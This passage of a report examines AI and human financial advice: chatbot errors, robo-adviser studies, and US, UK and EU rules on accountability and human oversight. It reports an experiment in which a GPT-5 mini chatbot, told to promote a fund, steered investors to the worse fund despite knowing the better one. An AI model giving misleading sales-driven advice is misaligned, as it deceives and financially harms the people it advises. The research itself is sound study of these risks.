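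Outdated rules also led to wrong answers. In one case that depended on which version of a rule applied, none of five answers was right without the text of the rule, but all five were right with it. When a software tool supplied an old version of the rule, the one model tested passed on the outdated result all five times. These attempts are too few to estimate how often chatbots get taxes wrong, but they show that a chatbot connected to an official-looking tool can give outdated answers if the tool is out of date.

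Instructing the models to check whether the data matched the client's question reduced wrong answers from 38 to 9. But the models also asked for clarification 33 times, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. A client who gets a question back every time may give up or go to a less careful chatbot.

Older chatbots also made basic mistakes. Gies College of Business' *From ChatGPT-3.5 to 4.0* (2026) describes how Sterling Raskie, a certified financial planner, assessed ChatGPT-4.0's advice on 21 situations. The advice omitted that lottery winnings are taxable. In a short follow-up, ChatGPT-5.0 made fewer mathematical mistakes, but Raskie still found its advice inadequate. Raskie is judging a possible competitor, and newer models may well do better. He says a good adviser would check a chatbot's answer against the websites of the tax and Social Security authorities. Clients can do this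 themselves if they suspect a mistake, but those who don't know that lottery winnings are taxable won't think to check.

### When the chatbot has something to sell

A chatbot can also have the right answer and recommend the wrong one. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment on what happens then. The three economists, from the University of Bayreuth, ran it in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks.

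Each investor decided how much of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final amount. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final amount. For each payment, the amount left after fees, before market returns, is:

(payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

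| Payment | Left with fund A | Left with fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 39.1 | 37.8 | A |
| 100 units | 89.2 | 91.2 | B |

Fund A is better for payments of up to 66 units, and fund B is better above that. Market returns multiply both results by the same factor, so they don't change which fund is better. Unlike the portfolio choices in the previous section, this choice has a single right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

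Among investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better of two funds. Other investors first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to a human adviser. The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and paid the human advisers £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
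|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and cut it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund without a sales instruction, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials.

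Telling investors about the bank's interest made no clear difference. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. But they didn't know which fund would trigger the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased. A more specific warning might work better. The disclosure could still have protected a few people, because its estimated effect when the chatbot promoted the worse fund has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

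The human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot, although the gap was smaller for professionals. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference between professionals and the chatbot was not statistically significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund. So a human adviser with the wrong incentive may be almost as harmful as a biased chatbot, although the chatbot can talk to every customer of a bank at once.

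A chatbot could easily mislead even the investors who did best without advice. Among those paying in 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of the 88% may have chosen correctly by luck, because picking the lower percentage fee gives the right answer for large payments. The same habit would explain why only 28% of those making smaller payments chose correctly without advice. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, between 74% and 86% of them did.

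The stakes were tiny, which probably made the advice more persuasive. Under the experiment's payment rules, choosing the wrong fund would cost someone investing 100 units about 6p on average, and someone investing 45 units about 4p. People might check more carefully before choosing a pension, but real funds often differ by a fraction of a percent a year, which looks just as unimportant and can add up to a large sum over 30 years.

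An ordinary chatbot user can't see the instructions behind the answer. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, about 7% of GPT-5.2's answers named Vanguard products, although almost nobody had mentioned the company. The reason may be harmless, since Vanguard is well known for cheap index funds, but a user can't tell from the answer whether it is.

A client could check the advice with a second chatbot that has nothing to sell. Given the payment and both sets of fees, GPT-5 mini would almost certainly have identified its own bad advice. But the client would first need a reason to be suspicious, and bad advice didn't feel very different from good advice. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

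## A hybrid robo-adviser: algorithms invest and people advise

A robo-adviser uses an algorithm to choose and manage a client's investments. Hybrid services add human advisers, who talk to clients but leave the portfolio to the algorithm. These advisers can't catch the algorithm's mistakes, so if they are worth paying for, it must be for another reason.

Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied about 55,000 clients of a large American hybrid service between 2014 and 2018. The paper doesn't name the company, but an earlier draft, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies it as Vanguard. Greig works at Vanguard, which has an interest in showing that its advisers are worth having.

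The clients were 64 years old on average and had a median of about $479,000 in the service. They gave their age, income and goals, and the algorithm drew up a financial plan and put them on one of five investment paths. Two of these paths covered about 96% of clients. A human adviser then explained the plan and completed the sign-up, and later helped with things like taxes and debt. The algorithm followed fixed rules and did not use an LLM.

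### Almost random assignment

Comparing advisers by how many clients they keep is usually misleading, because nervous clients may pick a different kind of adviser from confident ones. Here, new clients got whichever adviser was free for their first call and had room for more work, so clients of different advisers started out with similar wealth, portfolios and past returns. Their age and gender differed slightly, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

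Greig and colleagues rated each adviser by the share of clients who stayed in the service, then split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. For each client, they calculated the rating from the adviser's other clients only. Otherwise a client's departure would lower the adviser's rating, and the low rating would then seem to explain the departure.

They also checked that advisers had no noticeable effect on their clients' portfolios or returns. If one adviser's clients leave more often than another's, the reason must be something other than investment skill.

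However, all of these clients had access to a human adviser. The comparison shows that it matters which adviser a client gets, but it doesn't show how many clients would have left without one. An adviser who retains few clients might still be much better than no adviser, or might put clients off.

### Who stays when markets fall

| | Low-retention advisers | High-retention advisers |
|---|---|---|
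| Clients still enrolled after one year | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| Clients still enrolled after three years | 86.8% | 90.6% |
| Clients leaving in the month after a gain | 0.45% | 0.35% |
| Clients leaving in the month after a loss | 0.58% | 0.35% |
| Meeting time per client each year | 115 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Client's time on the website each year | 467 minutes | 401 minutes |

Most clients stayed whichever adviser they had. Over three years, a high-retention adviser kept about four more clients out of every 100 than a low-retention adviser. The gap more than doubled after a losing month, because clients of low-retention advisers became more likely to leave while clients of high-retention advisers hardly reacted.

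These were ordinary bad months, not a crash. According to the 2023 draft, the data end in March 2018, before the market falls of 2020 and 2022, so the study can't show whether a good adviser would keep clients calm if their savings fell by a third.

High-retention advisers initiated more meetings beyond the regular check-ins that the company required. Low-retention advisers spent more time with clients after markets had fallen, which was apparently too late to persuade some of them. Because nobody randomly assigned the meetings, the extra ones may just be a sign of a conscientious adviser, and requiring every adviser to hold another 18 minutes of meetings a year might not improve retention.

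Clients also gave different reasons for leaving. Those with low-retention advisers more often wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those with high-retention advisers more often complained about costs and performance. The better advisers seem to have explained the service well enough for clients to judge it on price and results.

### Three kinds of discomfort with algorithms

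People often avoid algorithms even when the algorithms do better than people. The 2023 draft breaks this algorithm aversion into three parts:

- Continuing dislike: having a machine manage their money bothers the client every month, however well it performs.
- Pessimism: the client expects the algorithm to earn less than it really does.
- Uncertainty: the client doesn't know how good the algorithm is, and so reads a lot into one bad month.

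Greig and colleagues put these into a model of a client who decides each month whether to stay. In simplified form:

value of staying = (m + u) × expected months left to invest

Here m is the extra monthly return that the client expects from the service, compared with investing alone. The other term, u, is the monthly benefit of being enrolled apart from the returns, such as help with taxes or peace of mind. Dislike of dealing with a machine lowers u, and pessimism lowers m. Uncertainty affects how quickly m changes when a new return comes in:

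new m = old m + (latest extra return − old m) ÷ (n + 1)

The number n is the client's confidence, measured in months of past returns. Greig and colleagues estimate that n starts at about 235 for new clients with a high-retention adviser and 140 for those with a low-retention one. If the first month is five percentage points worse than expected, the more confident client lowers m by about 0.02 points and the less confident one by about 0.035.

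The chance of leaving depends on the value of staying:

chance of leaving this month = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(value of staying ÷ 0.201))

The 0.201 allows for clients who leave for reasons outside the model. With 180 months left to invest and an m of 0.21%, the formulas give:

| | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit apart from returns (u) | 0.396% | 0.421% |
| Value of staying | 1.09 | 1.14 |
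| Chance of leaving this month | 0.44% | 0.35% |

The results are close to the real departure rates. The small difference in u is worth as much to the client as an extra return of 0.3% a year, roughly the fee for the service.

### What the human adviser changes

In the 2025 model, a client with a low-retention adviser would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth to be as well off as with a high-retention adviser. The gain would be worth 8.9% if only u, the benefit of belonging to the service, rose to the better adviser's level, and 0.4% if only the client's confidence did. So nearly all of the better adviser's value comes from making the service more pleasant or useful, and very little comes from teaching clients how well the algorithm works.

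This is a change from the 2023 draft, which used simpler regressions and concluded that continuing dislike and uncertainty were both important. That draft estimated that a high-retention adviser removed about 90% of clients' reaction to bad markets. The later version estimates the full model, but it assumes that every client starts with an accurate idea of the service's average return, so it can't measure pessimism. If good advisers make clients more optimistic about returns, the model will count at least some of this as a higher u.

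The two versions also differ on experienced clients. In the 2023 version, long-standing clients seemed to react little to bad markets, which suggested that they had learned to trust the algorithm. In the 2025 version, long-standing clients with low-retention advisers reacted almost as strongly as newer clients, and having a better adviser made more difference to long-standing clients than to new ones. (The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its table clearly shows this.) The advisers' effect therefore doesn't fade with time, which fits the view that clients value the continuing relationship. It should fade if advisers mainly gave clients information that they would eventually pick up from experience.

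The size of u is harder to believe, because even with a low-retention adviser it is worth about 4.8% a year, or 16 times the fee. Greig and colleagues suggest that clients may value the other services or expect higher returns than past performance justifies. A simpler explanation is that people rarely get round to closing an account. The model has no separate term for inertia, so it treats a client who has forgotten about the service the same as one who values it highly.

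Still, the design avoids some of the problems in the earlier cases, because an adviser who can't change the portfolio can't overturn a good recommendation or push clients towards the adviser's favourite investments as the private bankers in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study did. But the adviser can't fix a bad portfolio either, and a persuasive adviser would keep clients in a bad service just as effectively as in a good one.

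### Does the client benefit from staying?

Retention benefits Vanguard whether or not it benefits clients, because clients who stay keep paying fees. Greig and colleagues estimate that a high-retention adviser brings the firm extra lifetime fees of 0.26% (in the paper's text) or 0.16% (in its table) of the client's assets. For the average account of $758,000, that is between about $1,200 and $2,000.

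The client's estimated gain of 9.6% is far larger, but it doesn't resolve the objection because it is inferred from how rarely clients leave. If an adviser talks a client into staying against their interests, that still counts as a benefit to the client in the model.

Had they left the service, most clients probably wouldn't have sold everything in a panic. The most common reason for leaving, given by 29%, was wanting to manage their own money. Leavers who had low-retention advisers were 50% more likely than other leavers to keep an account at the same company and invest for themselves. Clients who leave the service may therefore stay in the stock market, but the study measures only whether they leave the service.

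A client who leaves and keeps the same funds saves the fee of about 0.3% a year but loses the adviser's help and has to rebalance the portfolio themselves. An adviser who persuades such a client to stay may mostly be helping the firm.

A client who goes back to old habits could do much worse. Before joining, clients held about 23% of their money in cash on average, compared with 2% a year after joining. Suppose a client leaves and moves 21% of their money back into cash:

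annual cost of leaving = 21% × (return on investments − return on cash) − 0.3%

If investments earn four percentage points a year more than cash, leaving costs the client 0.84% − 0.3%, or about 0.54% a year. Staying is worthwhile if investments earn more than about 1.4 points above cash. This estimate doesn't account for the lower risk of holding cash. Some clients may also have held unusually large amounts of cash when they joined because they were looking for somewhere to invest it.

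Greig and colleagues also report that clients in the service earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than self-directed investors, after the advisory fee. That isn't a fair estimate of what leavers lose, because people weren't randomly assigned to the service and some of the self-directed investors held only cash. Data on what the leavers held and earned afterwards would be more useful, and Vanguard should be able to get it for those who kept their accounts.

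The fee is low compared with the 1% that many advisers charge, but it grows with the size of the account. A client with the average account pays about $2,300 a year for portfolio management, roughly two hours of meetings and the adviser's work between them. A wealthy client who only wants someone to talk to might do better with an adviser who charges by the hour.

### When clients must approve each change

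A French robo-adviser gives the client the final say over the portfolio. A large asset manager introduced it into workplace savings plans in 2017, and Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied it in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the data. The savers in the study had a median of about €13,000 in their plans and were much less wealthy than Vanguard's clients.

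The robo-adviser, which also follows fixed rules, proposes a portfolio and sets it up if the client agrees. When the portfolio drifts too far from its target mix, the client gets an email and can log in to approve a correction. Nothing changes without that approval, so the client is the human in the loop.

Bianchi and Brière compared about 14,000 people who took the service with a sample of people who had started to sign up but declined. Those who took it logged in more often and held about three percentage points more in shares. Their annual returns rose by about 2.6 percentage points relative to the returns of those who declined.

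The extra shares can't explain much of this gain. Even if shares earned ten points a year more than other assets, holding three points more of them would add only 0.3 points. To isolate the effect of rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière looked at people who had declined the service but whose portfolios were already close to what the robo-adviser would have recommended. The gain over this group was about 1.2 points a year. People who accept such a service may also differ from those who refuse it in ways the data don't capture, so the true benefit could be smaller.

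The evidence on the emails is stronger. Bianchi and Brière knew the rules for sending them, so they could work out when decliners would have received one. Clients who got an email were much more likely to rebalance, and their share of stocks moved back towards the target. Decliners who traded when they would have received an email tended to move away from the target.

Bianchi and Brière then calculated what clients would have earned if the robo-adviser had made every correction automatically:

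| | Value of €100 after almost four years |
|---|---|
| Automatic rebalancing (calculated) | €112.85 |
| Client approves each change | €112.61 |
| Similar investors who declined the service | €107.03 |

Letting clients make the final decision cost them 24 cents per €100, or about €84 on the average plan of €34,811. The paper gives the annual cost as 0.054% in one place and 0.025% in another, and the figures in the table match 0.054%.

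The cost was low partly because clients had little to get wrong. They received an email in fewer than one month in ten and held only about 22% in shares. When they did rebalance, they followed the recommendation about 85% of the time. They differed from the robo-adviser mostly by doing nothing. The cost could be higher for clients with riskier portfolios or a service that needs more frequent decisions.

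Results also varied widely around the average. The 1% of clients who lost most by keeping control would have earned at least 4.1 points a year more with automatic rebalancing, while the 1% who gained most did at least 8.7 points better by making their own decisions.

Clients rebalanced after only 22.5% of emails in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. Rebalancing after a fall usually means buying more shares, which frightened investors don't want to do. In an interview with Toulouse School of Economics, *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), Bianchi argues that keeping people involved costs little and may help them learn about investing. The study didn't test whether clients learned anything, and Bianchi acknowledges that any educational benefit may be fragile when markets fall.

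A phone call from a human adviser might persuade more clients to act on those emails. The Vanguard results make this plausible, but advisers there only had to persuade people to leave their investments alone, which is easier than persuading them to buy shares in a falling market. Alternatively, the robo-adviser could rebalance automatically unless the client objects. Clients would keep the final say, and those who did nothing would still have their portfolios rebalanced.

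### Advisers are using LLM tools, but does the advice improve?

Both services date from before advisers had LLMs. PLANADVISER reports that in J.D. Power's 2026 survey, 73% of American advisers employed by firms were actively using AI of some kind, up from 44% a year earlier. Among independent advisers, the share rose from 19% to 42%.

Morningstar found no evidence that advisers who used AI more extensively spent significantly more time with clients, although AI could in principle take over paperwork and free up time for the conversations that seem to keep clients happy. These advisers may be using the time they save to take on new clients, or may not be saving much time yet.

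InvestmentNews' *AI adoption at RIAs boosts advisor productivity, not pink slips* reports that assets per adviser grew by a median of 22% in a year at larger firms that disclosed using AI, compared with 12% at firms of the same size that didn't. The researchers warn against attributing the whole difference to AI. Firms that adopt AI early may have been growing faster anyway, and assets per adviser don't measure whether clients got better advice.

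Firms may face commercial pressure to go further in this direction. Fortune (2026) reports that 110,000 American financial advisers are expected to retire by 2034. If the remaining advisers use AI to serve more people, each client could get less of the personal attention that high-retention advisers provide.

A randomised trial would help to settle whether LLM tools improve advice, but no trial with practising advisers seems to have finished. Researchers at HEC Montréal have registered an experiment in which Canadian financial planners will advise hypothetical clients with or without a generative AI tool. The AEA RCT Registry entry, *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, lists it as in development, with an end date of 31 December 2026. The experiment should show whether the tool changes the quality of recommendations, but with hypothetical clients it can't test whether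 real ones would panic and close their accounts.

### Would clients accept a chatbot in the adviser's role?

Most people say they don't want AI to replace financial advisers. In a survey reported in Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI*, 52% of Americans preferred to talk to a human for financial advice, and only 10% would choose an AI tool alone. Nearly half wanted a human when planning for retirement or managing money in uncertain times.

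A co-author of a McKinsey report told Fortune that more than a third of consumers use tools such as Claude and ChatGPT for investment guidance, and that many do so before meeting their adviser. These clients already use a chatbot for part of the adviser's supporting role, even if they wouldn't want to rely on it completely.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, McCreadie (2025) tested LLM advisers in a laboratory study with 64 participants. The LLMs were often as good as human advisers at finding out what people wanted, though they struggled when a person's wishes conflicted. Participants didn't seem to notice whether the advice was good. They were more satisfied with an extroverted chatbot and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice.

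If most of a good adviser's value comes from how clients feel about being enrolled, a friendly chatbot replacing the human adviser might provide much of that value cheaply. But a company that chose its chatbot by how many clients stayed could easily end up with the most likeable one, and clients would be unlikely to notice if its advice was poor. The savings bank experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests a similar risk with human advisers.

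Hybrid services could test this much as Vanguard assigned its advisers. They could randomly give new clients a human adviser, a chatbot, or a chatbot with a human available on request, while the same algorithm manages all the portfolios. They would need to follow the clients who leave as well as those who stay, and compare what they all hold after a market fall. Otherwise they would only learn which kind of adviser is best at keeping customers.

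## Who answers for AI advice under financial rules

In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, an authorised firm is responsible for an unsuitable recommendation whether a person or software produced it. A company like Vanguard would therefore still have to answer for the advice if it replaced its human advisers with a chatbot. With a few exceptions, the rules don't require a person to approve each recommendation. A client's protection depends much more on whether the firm is authorised than on whether a person was involved.

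### United States: best interest, with or without a person

Anyone paid to advise on investments generally has to register with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. Advisers have a fiduciary duty, which means they must understand a client's goals and finances and act in the client's best interest. Brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers have a similar duty under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. They also answer to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

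Since 2002, the SEC has offered a form of registration for firms that advise clients only through software on an interactive website. Staff at these firms may not add their own advice to what the software recommends, so a firm that involves a human adviser could lose its registration.

The SEC has no special rules for advisers who use AI. It proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software in 2023 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026 its investment management director told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

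FINRA also applies its existing rules to AI. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says firms using AI agents "may" consider, among other things, where to put a human in the loop. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post on the kinds of agent that firms are trying, adds that these observations create no new requirements and remove no existing ones. The law firm Baker Donelson says in *FINRA's GenAI Playbook* that "The AI did it" won't be a defence for brokers.

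FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, makes more specific suggestions. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log what the agents do, and decide who can shut them down. An agent with these limits could still draft a recommendation, but a person or another system would have to carry it out.

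Recommendations for some retirement products need a named person's approval. For example, when a broker recommends a deferred variable annuity, an insurance product used to save for retirement, a qualified supervisor has to approve the recommendation before the application goes to the insurer.

### United Kingdom: a named manager for the system

In the UK, firms need permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give personal investment advice. They must take reasonable steps to make sure a recommendation suits the client's goals, finances, knowledge and ability to bear losses. The Consumer Duty also requires them to avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

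The FCA doesn't plan extra rules for AI. In November 2026 it published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even when another company supplies the AI. Firms must show they understand how much autonomy a system has and what controls it needs.

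The UK's Senior Managers Regime makes named people answerable for what a firm does. The FCA can take action against an executive who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. An executive in charge of advice answers for how the firm runs it, but doesn't have to read every recommendation.

The main exception again concerns pensions. A person who wants to give up a guaranteed salary-linked pension worth more than £30,000 must first take advice, and a qualified pension transfer specialist must give or check it. The person usually can't reverse the decision, so a careful check is more valuable.

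In April 2026 the UK also introduced targeted support, a cheaper alternative to personal advice. According to the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025), firms can make suggestions designed for groups of people with common characteristics. For example, a pension provider might write one suggestion for customers in their thirties who hold all their savings in cash. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* explains that the firm assesses suitability for the whole group when it writes the suggestion, and not again for each customer. Software could then deliver it to thousands of people. Careful human review at the design stage can therefore cover many customers, but a mistake there can also reach all of them.

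The FCA estimates that about 23 million people are underserved by the market for advice and guidance. Targeted support may help some of them, but it is less personal than what a chatbot offers. *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, notes that regulated firms complain they can't offer the personalised support that people already get from chatbots outside the rules.

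### European Union: investment advice is not "high-risk" AI

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms to be authorised by a national regulator before they give personal recommendations. Firms must ask about the client's knowledge, finances and goals, and recommend only what is suitable. Under the detailed rules, using an electronic system to give advice does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

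The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, confirmed in a 2024 statement that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covers public chatbots that staff use without their managers' approval.

The EU AI Act adds strict duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In finance, those uses are judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice isn't included, so an AI adviser is not high-risk just because it recommends investments. It could become high-risk if it also decided whether the client qualified for a loan.

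The duties for these listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Chatbot providers already have to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the Act had created uncertainty about AI agents in finance. One possible reason is that a single agent might compare investments, arrange a loan and buy insurance in one conversation, but only some of that work would be on the list of high-risk uses.

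### What Article 14 asks of a human overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

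A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amount of oversight should match the risk and the system's autonomy.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is identifying people from biometric data at a distance, where two qualified people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

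Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but being aware of the problem may not do much to prevent it, since the analysts in the phishing trial knew the agent made mistakes and still often accepted them. To meet the purpose of Article 14, a firm would have to measure how many planted mistakes its reviewers catch, which would be much more expensive than a training slide about automation bias but probably much more useful.

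### The same bad pension advice from three sources

Suppose a 63-year-old has 200,000 (in pounds, dollars or euros) in a pension account and plans to start spending it in two years. She explains this and asks how to invest the money. The answer is to move everything into a single fund of technology shares. She does, and the fund falls by 40%, leaving her with 120,000. A suitable mix of investments would have fallen by 10%, leaving 180,000. A fair payment would put her where suitable advice would have left her:

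compensation = value with suitable advice − actual value = 180,000 − 120,000 = 60,000

She can't expect to recover the full 80,000 she lost, because suitable investments would also have lost money. Whether she gets the 60,000 depends on where the advice came from.

| Source of the advice | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | She can sue the provider, with uncertain prospects | She can sue, but has no access to the ombudsman | She can sue under national law, with uncertain prospects |
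| Authorised firm's chatbot | The firm is liable, through arbitration or the courts | The firm is liable, through the ombudsman or the courts | The firm is liable, through a national complaints body or the courts |
| Human adviser using AI | The firm is liable, and regulators can also discipline the adviser | The firm is liable, and the FCA can also ban the adviser | The firm is liable, and the adviser may face sanctions under national rules |

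If the advice came from an authorised firm, the route to compensation is clearest in the UK. She complains to the firm and, if it refuses to pay, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free, and its decision binds the firm if she accepts it. If the firm has gone bust, a compensation scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad advice, which would cover her whole claim.

In the United States, a broker's customer can take the firm to FINRA arbitration. An investment adviser's client usually has to use whatever process the contract sets, which may also be arbitration. EU countries have their own complaints bodies, and not all of them can force a firm to pay. American and EU investor protection schemes mainly replace assets that go missing when a firm fails, so they generally don't cover losses from bad advice. National pension law can also change the details in the EU, because MiFID II doesn't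 cover every kind of pension.

In all these places, she has essentially the same claim against the firm whether its chatbot advised her on its own or an adviser approved the answer. The firm may be able to recover the money from its AI supplier, but that is between the two companies.

The general chatbot is a much harder case. In the United States, its provider might count as an unregistered investment adviser. The law exempts publishers who give the same impersonal advice to everyone, but that exemption is hard to apply to an answer based on one person's pension. Even so, the user would probably have to sue under ordinary state law, and the provider would cite its terms of use and warnings in its defense.

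The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026). The objection has some force, because this client supplied the facts an adviser would have asked for and got a specific recommendation. The FCA has since moved some way towards Fatchett's view. Albu reports that it now warns technology companies that they may need authorisation to give financial advice, and accepts that the question is complex when a model relies on personal context.

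Mills (2026) found in *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, that about 26% of people in the UK trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. Only 9% use traditional advice. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that 40% of young investors wrongly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. The FCA is asking providers for clear disclaimers, which might correct that belief but would not give clients access to an ombudsman. Mills recommended that the FCA start a review of such chatbots within three to six months, or by early January 2027.

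In the EU, a provider that gives personal recommendations as a business may also need authorisation. Otherwise the client has to rely on national contract and negligence law. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market from 9 December 2026, compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for losses from bad investments. The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but doesn't give them compensation. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, cite critics who think both the Act and the UK's approach do too little for the people AI systems affect. Judging by financial advice, the critics are right about general chatbots, but clients of authorised firms are reasonably well protected.

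### Does accountability require a human in the loop?

Many people think somebody has to approve AI advice because software can't be held responsible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* describes a related concern about "responsibility gaps". If nobody had real control over a recommendation, it may seem that nobody deserves the blame for it. Researchers developed the idea of "meaningful human control" to close these gaps.

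Firms already answer for automated advice, so this argument is wrong about compensation. The client in the example has the same claim for 60,000 with or without a reviewer, and a firm has more money to pay it than the reviewer.

A reviewer can even make accountability worse. If one person has to approve 300 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, each gets 90 seconds, which is hardly enough to read about the client, let alone work out whether a different portfolio would be better. When a recommendation goes wrong, the firm can point to the reviewer's signature, although the reviewer never had a realistic chance to exercise judgement. The managers who set the workload deserve more of the blame. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the firm needs 14 reviewers for the same work, and its clients will have to pay for them.

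Firms may also want approvals because of liability. Freshfields expects a firm to require a person to confirm each step of a transaction if it is unsure who would be liable for a third-party agent's mistakes. That person could be the client. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes two options, approving each transaction or letting an agent act within set limits. Approval shows that the client agreed to a transaction, but it doesn't make bad advice suitable, as with the 63-year-old who agreed to buy the technology fund.

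The best argument for having a qualified person review AI advice is that the reviewer can be questioned and disciplined. An ombudsman can ask why the reviewer thought a fund was suitable for someone about to retire. An AI model can also explain its answer on request, but the explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer. A regulator can end the reviewer's career. If it only fines the firm, the shareholders pay and the people who caused the problem may keep their jobs. A reviewer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse a bad recommendation, even one that would make the firm money.

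This is a good argument for some human review, but only if the reviewer has enough time, the client's full details and the authority to refuse. Freshfields reports a similar view in the Mills Review, which does not treat a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself and expects firms to decide what reviewers see and how they record objections. The amount of review should depend on the risk and on whether anyone can reverse the decision. The rules on pension transfers already work this way.

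For routine advice, regulators could question and discipline the manager who chose the system, tested it and set its limits, and who had more control over the outcome than a reviewer approving 300 answers a day. But fault is hard to prove. A manager who took reasonable steps may escape punishment even if thousands of clients got bad advice, and Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems gain autonomy. According to Freshfields, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they use. Without that guidance, managers may add a reviewer to every recommendation mainly to protect themselves.

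## Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

On average, a person working with AI does better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. This finding comes from hundreds of experiments, mostly outside security and finance.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

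The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored about 2.3 points lower than the better of the two alone. The conversion is approximate because g includes a small correction for small samples.

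| Person with AI, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI clearly did better than people alone, but they did not beat the better of the two. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. One experiment used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and reached 90% with the AI.

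Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results, since a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they studied, but they didn't test it.

The type of task also mattered. A person with AI did worse than the better of the two at choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and slightly better at creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). Sorting alerts and picking one of seven portfolios are choices between fixed options, while writing up a penetration test is closer to creating something.

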